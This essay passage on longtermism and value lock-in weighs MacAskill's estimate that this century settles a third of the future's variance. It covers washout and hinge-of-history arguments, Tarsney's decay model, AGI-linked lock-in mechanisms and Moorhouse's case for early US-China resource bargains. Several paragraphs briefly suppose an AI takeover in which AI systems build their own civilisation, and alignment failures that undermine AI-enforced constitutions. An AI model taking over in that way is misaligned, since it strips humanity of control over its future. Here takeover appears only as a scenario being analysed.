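Natural disasters large enough to undo a lock-in are much rarer. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was the largest to hit Earth in the last 100 million years, and an AI-run institution could probably survive even that. Changes in the Sun should make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, but a civilisation could move to other stars long before then. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure what could happen over trillions of years, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old and scientists have studied it for a few centuries.

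Aliens may be a greater threat to a very long lock-in. Hanson expects any civilisation from Earth to face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues cite models that put the first sighting of another civilisation billions of years away, even under assumptions that make aliens fairly common. MacAskill thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did.

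If settled territory were impossible to conquer, a locked-in civilisation that met aliens could keep its territory. If not, the outcome would be very hard to predict. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe should make it impossible to travel beyond the few dozen nearest galaxies. An institution that dominated its own cluster of galaxies by then would never face outside interference again.

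A lock-in can matter even if, as Hanson concludes, lasting "forever" is not really at issue. If values became locked in by 2100 and aliens ended the lock-in a billion years later, those values would have lasted about 200,000 times as long as recorded history so far. They would have been in force for more than 99.9999% of the time between now and the aliens' arrival. Finnveden and colleagues' definition explicitly covers this case.

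The case less clearly meets MacAskill's standard of lasting for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. If civilisation continued for a trillion years, the first billion would be only 0.1% of the total. But the locked-in values could influence what came afterwards, because they would have determined how much territory the civilisation had settled and what it wanted from the aliens.

One lock-in might also be followed by another. Karnofsky points out that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to adopt it, whereas a society that pursues lock-in for even a few years could make it last indefinitely. Suppose an open world has a 0.1% chance each year of locking in its values, and a locked-in world has a 0.001% chance each year of opening up again. Over the long run, the world would be locked in about 99% of the time, and each lock-in would last 100,000 years on average.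 But each lock-in could preserve different values, so this century's values might survive only until the first lock-in ended.

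## How much of the future could be settled this century?

Few people have tried to estimate how much of the long-run future this century will settle. In the Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, such as AI-enforced constitutions and the division of space, so these causes would account for more than a sixth of the total variance.

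### What a third of the variance means

Suppose the future will be either excellent, worth 100, or worthless, worth 0, and that the two outcomes are equally likely today. The variance in the future's value is 2,500. Now suppose that by 2100 a well-informed observer will put the chance of the excellent future at either 79% or 21%. The variance will then be about 1,660, a third lower.

The expected fall would also be a third if events this century had a one in three chance of settling the outcome completely and a two in three chance of changing nothing. MacAskill's figure fits either case, so it is not an estimate of the chance that values become locked in.

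It is also his own judgement, and he offers no model for it. He thinks AGI is likely this century and that explosive technological and industrial growth would more likely than not follow. One country or alliance would then probably become far more powerful than the rest, and people with that much power would probably try to keep it. He draws on history for the last step. Between 1209 and 1229, for example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. The crusade shows that rulers try to entrench beliefs and can destroy rival ones. But the same Church lost much of northern Europe to Protestantism within the next two centuries.

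Other estimates are narrower. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, MacAskill and Mia Taylor each estimate the chance that fewer than 20 people will control nearly all the world's resources at some point in the next century or so, assuming that AI does not take over. Taylor's estimates range from 20% to 25%, depending on when AI research becomes fully automated, and MacAskill's from about 14% to 20%. Such a concentration of power would settle who ruled, but it would not necessarily lock in the rulers' values, because they could still change their minds.

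### Do the effects wash out?

The opposing view is that later events will eventually override the effects of almost anything people do now. Those who hold it often make an exception for extinction, which looks permanent. MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable. Aliens might also settle this part of the universe. If each had an independent 50% chance of happening, the chance that the region would stay empty would be only 25%.

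Preventing extinction would therefore mainly change who lives here. If the replacement would be just as good on average, preventing extinction would still be worthwhile, but only about a quarter as valuable as it first seemed. Preventing an AI takeover is harder to defend on the wash-out view. AI systems that took over would probably build their own civilisation, so calling a takeover worse in the long run requires predicting that a human civilisation would be better than theirs, and the wash-out view rules out such long-range predictions. This reply is a problem for people who make an exception for AI takeover as well as extinction, but it does not show that effects on values last. A consistent sceptic could accept it and work only on preventing extinction.

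*The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* considers an infinite universe in which every action goes on having random good and bad effects forever. The running total of these effects could swing any distance in either direction, so nobody could say which of two actions did more good. Even someone who was 99.9% sure that the universe was not like this would be unable to compare the actions, because of the remaining 0.1% chance. This is a serious problem for adding up value over all time, but it has no bearing on whether a particular regime's values would survive the next million years.

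### How fast do effects fade?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney treats the dispute as a question about rates. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent extinction would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next 1,000 years by one in 50 trillion, a deliberately pessimistic figure.

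After those 1,000 years, the difference made by the second project lasts until the first "nullifying event". This could be a catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the project saved, or the point at which a new civilisation would have filled the gap if the project had failed. If these events occur at a constant rate r, the chance that none has happened after t years is exp(−rt), as with the annual failure rates earlier.

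If people stay on Earth, they produce the same value every year, so the total is proportional to 1/r. If they spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. The integral of t³exp(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so making nullifying events ten times rarer multiplies the value by about 10,000. This scaling holds until the settlers run out of stars in the Milky Way. The table shows how many times more valuable the extinction project is than the health programmes.

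| Nullifying events per year | With space settlement | On Earth only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million | 0.012 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the value rises about 140 billion-fold with space settlement and a thousandfold without it. The extinction project and the health programmes are equally good at an annual failure rate of about one in 7,400 with settlement and one in 83 million without. At the earlier estimate for official support for Confucianism, about one failure in 2,000 years, the extinction project would be worth about half a percent as much as the health programmes, even with space settlement.

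Tarsney's model also applies to changes in values, which can stop making a difference either because they are reversed or because they would have happened later anyway. Suppose campaigners in Norland win legal rights for AI systems in 2060, and the chance of repeal is one in 10,000 a year. If they had lost, later campaigners would have had a one in 100 chance of winning each year. The 2060 victory then makes a difference for only about a century on average, although the law may last 10,000 years. Tarsney suspects that values and institutions have higher rates of these nullifying events than extinction does, because they are easier to reverse or to improve later. A lock-in mechanism could make both kinds of event much rarer, because a regime that prevented repeal after a victory could also prevent new campaigns after a defeat.

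Nobody knows the true rate, and uncertainty about it favours the long-term project. Even if there were only a one in 1,000 chance of space settlement, and then a one in 1,000 chance that the rate was as low as one in a million, the extinction project would still be worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. Tarsney warns that this conclusion may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, which many people think should not determine decisions. The conclusion also doesn't support MacAskill's one-third estimate, because a one in a million chance can account for most of the expected value of a donation while hardly affecting how much of the future is likely to be settled this century.

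### Is this century likely to be decisive?

The best-known argument against singling out the present comes from an earlier paper by MacAskill (2020). *Are we living at the hinge of history?* starts with the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential people who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, that chance is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only 100 trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million.

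Raising the probability of a claim from one in 100 million to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about three, and the arguments about AI and lock-in are informal. MacAskill therefore thinks that people who seem to be living at the most important moment in history are more likely to be mistaken. He cites Li Si, who in the third century BC advised the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages", though the resulting dynasty lasted only 15 years.

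MacAskill measures influence by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount directly instead of investing it for later. A hunter-gatherer whose choices shaped all later history would not count as influential, because nobody at the time could have known what was at stake. This century could therefore settle a great deal without giving anyone much influence. But a similar doubt applies to the one-third estimate. If civilisation lasted a million centuries and each settled an equal share of the variance, this century's share would be a millionth.

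In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that the very low starting probability depends on assuming a vast future population. People who call this century decisive often do so because humanity might not survive it. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the current generation are the last, the chance that a given person is among the million most influential people from now on is at least one in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times the figure MacAskill gets by assuming a trillion trillion successors.

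Lock-in is another reason to expect early centuries to matter more, because a permanent lock-in can happen only once. Suppose each century has a 10% chance of permanent lock-in if none has happened before it. The chance that lock-in happens in the first century is then 10%, and the chance that it happens in the hundredth is about 0.0003%. MacAskill acknowledges this effect in a footnote but treats it as part of the discount on future opportunities, not as part of a period's influence.

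MacAskill also accepts that the economy is growing unusually fast at present. If growth continued at even 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to produce ten billion billion times today's world output. Growth this fast must therefore be brief, and a period of fast invention is more likely than a slow one to produce whichever technology turns out to be critical. In 2020 MacAskill thought this argument could justify singling out the next few thousand years but not the present century, and that people might stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. His 2025 estimate assumes that AGI will probably arrive within decades and bring space settlement soon afterwards, so it depends heavily on the AI forecasts.

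Schliesser questions the view of history behind the idea of lock-in. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. According to Schliesser, the comparison depends on three contentious claims: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape future values, and that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity.

The historical evidence for the third claim is mixed. Old constitutions tend to be more stable than young ones, but the changes in attitudes to slavery and homosexuality suggest that even very old values can change. The one-third estimate could hold even if this claim is false, because MacAskill expects new technology to make values hard to change. But the estimate does depend on the first claim, because if economic and military competition has already determined which values will win, this century might make them permanent without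 settling anything that was still open.

### Mechanisms that arrive together

The chances of the different lock-in mechanisms are linked through AGI, so they shouldn't be combined as if they were independent. AI-run institutions need AGI or something close to it, and AGI would greatly speed up work on life extension, brain emulation and space settlement. If AGI does not arrive this century, most of these mechanisms probably won't either.

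Suppose five mechanisms each have a 30% chance of locking in values by 2100. The table compares independent mechanisms with ones that all need AGI, keeping each mechanism's own chance at 30% in every row.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one works | Chance that all five work |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mechanisms | 83% | 0.2% |
| All need AGI, which has a 90% chance of arriving | 78% | 0.4% |
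| All need AGI, which has a 50% chance of arriving | 49% | 3.9% |

The shared dependence on AGI makes little difference to the total for the century if AGI is almost certain to arrive by 2100. MacAskill relies on the 90% forecast mentioned earlier. If almost nothing would be settled without AGI, his one-third estimate implies that about 37% of the variance would be settled with it. Lowering the chance of AGI to 80% would then reduce the overall figure only from 33% to 30%. What happens after AGI arrives is therefore the larger uncertainty for the century.

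The mechanisms' shared dependence on AGI matters more over shorter periods, when its arrival is less certain. It also means several mechanisms could become feasible within a few years of one another. A government might have to decide on military robots, treatments for ageing and the ownership of asteroids during a single term in office, and a mistake about one could affect the others. The remaining probabilities are not independent either. If alignment failed, founders could not rely on AI to enforce a constitution or a treaty. If one country dominated the world early, it could decide who received life-extending treatments and who owned the stars.

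### Bargains that cannot wait

If many permanent choices may arrive at once, the usual advice is to delay as many as possible until people know more. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse argues that some agreements can't wait, because both sides will accept them only while neither knows who will win.

Moorhouse imagines that either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage, leaving the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with one. He assumes that each government values every tenfold increase equally, so going from one unit to ten matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, each would then accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of the gamble. A deal needs only 200 units to satisfy both, and the other 9,800 are a gain they can divide.

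| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |

Waiting reduces this gain on average. Suppose each government has a 50% chance of winning today, and next year's news will raise one government's chance to 90%. The gain will then fall from 98% to 60%, whichever government the news favours. An equal split is acceptable to both governments only while neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

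The result depends heavily on how governments value resources. An ideological leader who valued the thousandth star as much as the first would see no benefit in trading an even chance of everything for a certain half, except perhaps to avoid a war. The deal would also have to hold after one side realised that it could win. Moorhouse suggests that both countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither gained a decisive advantage, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the agreement. But the best time to sign is before anyone has tested these methods. Moorhouse is more hopeful than not that a deal could hold, but he considers agreements between major powers the hardest kind to arrange.

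The case for delay is that people may give something away before they understand its value. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich. Claims to sunlight or distant stars would be even harder to value. An early deal between two governments would also bind people who had no part in it. Schliesser (2023) makes a similar complaint about MacAskill and his allies in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*. He thinks they presume to legislate for humanity without the consent of living or future people.

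Safeguards could limit the damage. Moorhouse suggests a cap on how much anyone can commit, perhaps 10% of their eventual claim, and a clause that cancels a deal if a later AI system judges that it was unwise when signed. Short agreements, like the renewable pauses described earlier, would also let the parties reconsider. But if one country pulled far ahead before an agreement came up for renewal, the new terms would reflect its strength, and much of the benefit of bargaining early would be lost.

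Governments could avoid part of this conflict by agreeing early how to divide resources, while leaving open what each would do with its share. Better knowledge would help them decide how to use the resources, but they could no longer agree on shares once they knew who was going to win.

### Would later AGI leave more room for influence?

The time available for such choices depends on when AI automates AI research. Taylor and MacAskill compare full automation in 2027, 2035 and 2045. They tentatively conclude that work on preventing an AI takeover has the most influence if automation is two to ten years away. Researchers who can start immediately may achieve the most if automation comes early, while funders need more time to use their money well. Work on making the future better in other ways probably has the most influence if automation is more than ten years away.

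They also expect a later transition to be slower, which would give institutions more warning. People would have had longer to study the problems, and an AI takeover would be less likely to make other improvements irrelevant. But the people who now work on AI safety have close links with the leading companies, and would probably lose influence if governments or Chinese developers took the lead.

Taylor and MacAskill also estimate how good the future would be if AI did not take over. Both get the highest value for 2035, which is 29% higher than for 2027 in Taylor's estimates and 54% higher in MacAskill's. The value for 2045 is lower than for 2035, mainly because they think China would be more likely to lead, and that power would be more likely to become extremely concentrated if China led. They call several of their inputs guesses, and say that estimates made on a different day could easily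 have favoured the earliest date.

Taylor's guesses also affect the case for an early bargain. She gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage if automation comes in 2027, and China 10%. For 2035, the chances are 55% and 30%. If one of the two countries does gain such an advantage, the chance that it is the United States is therefore about 89% for 2027 and 65% for 2035. By Moorhouse's formula, the gain from a bargain would be 62% of all resources with automation in 2027 and 96% in 2035. The United States would insist on at least 38% of the resources for 2027, but would accept as little as 4% for 2035.
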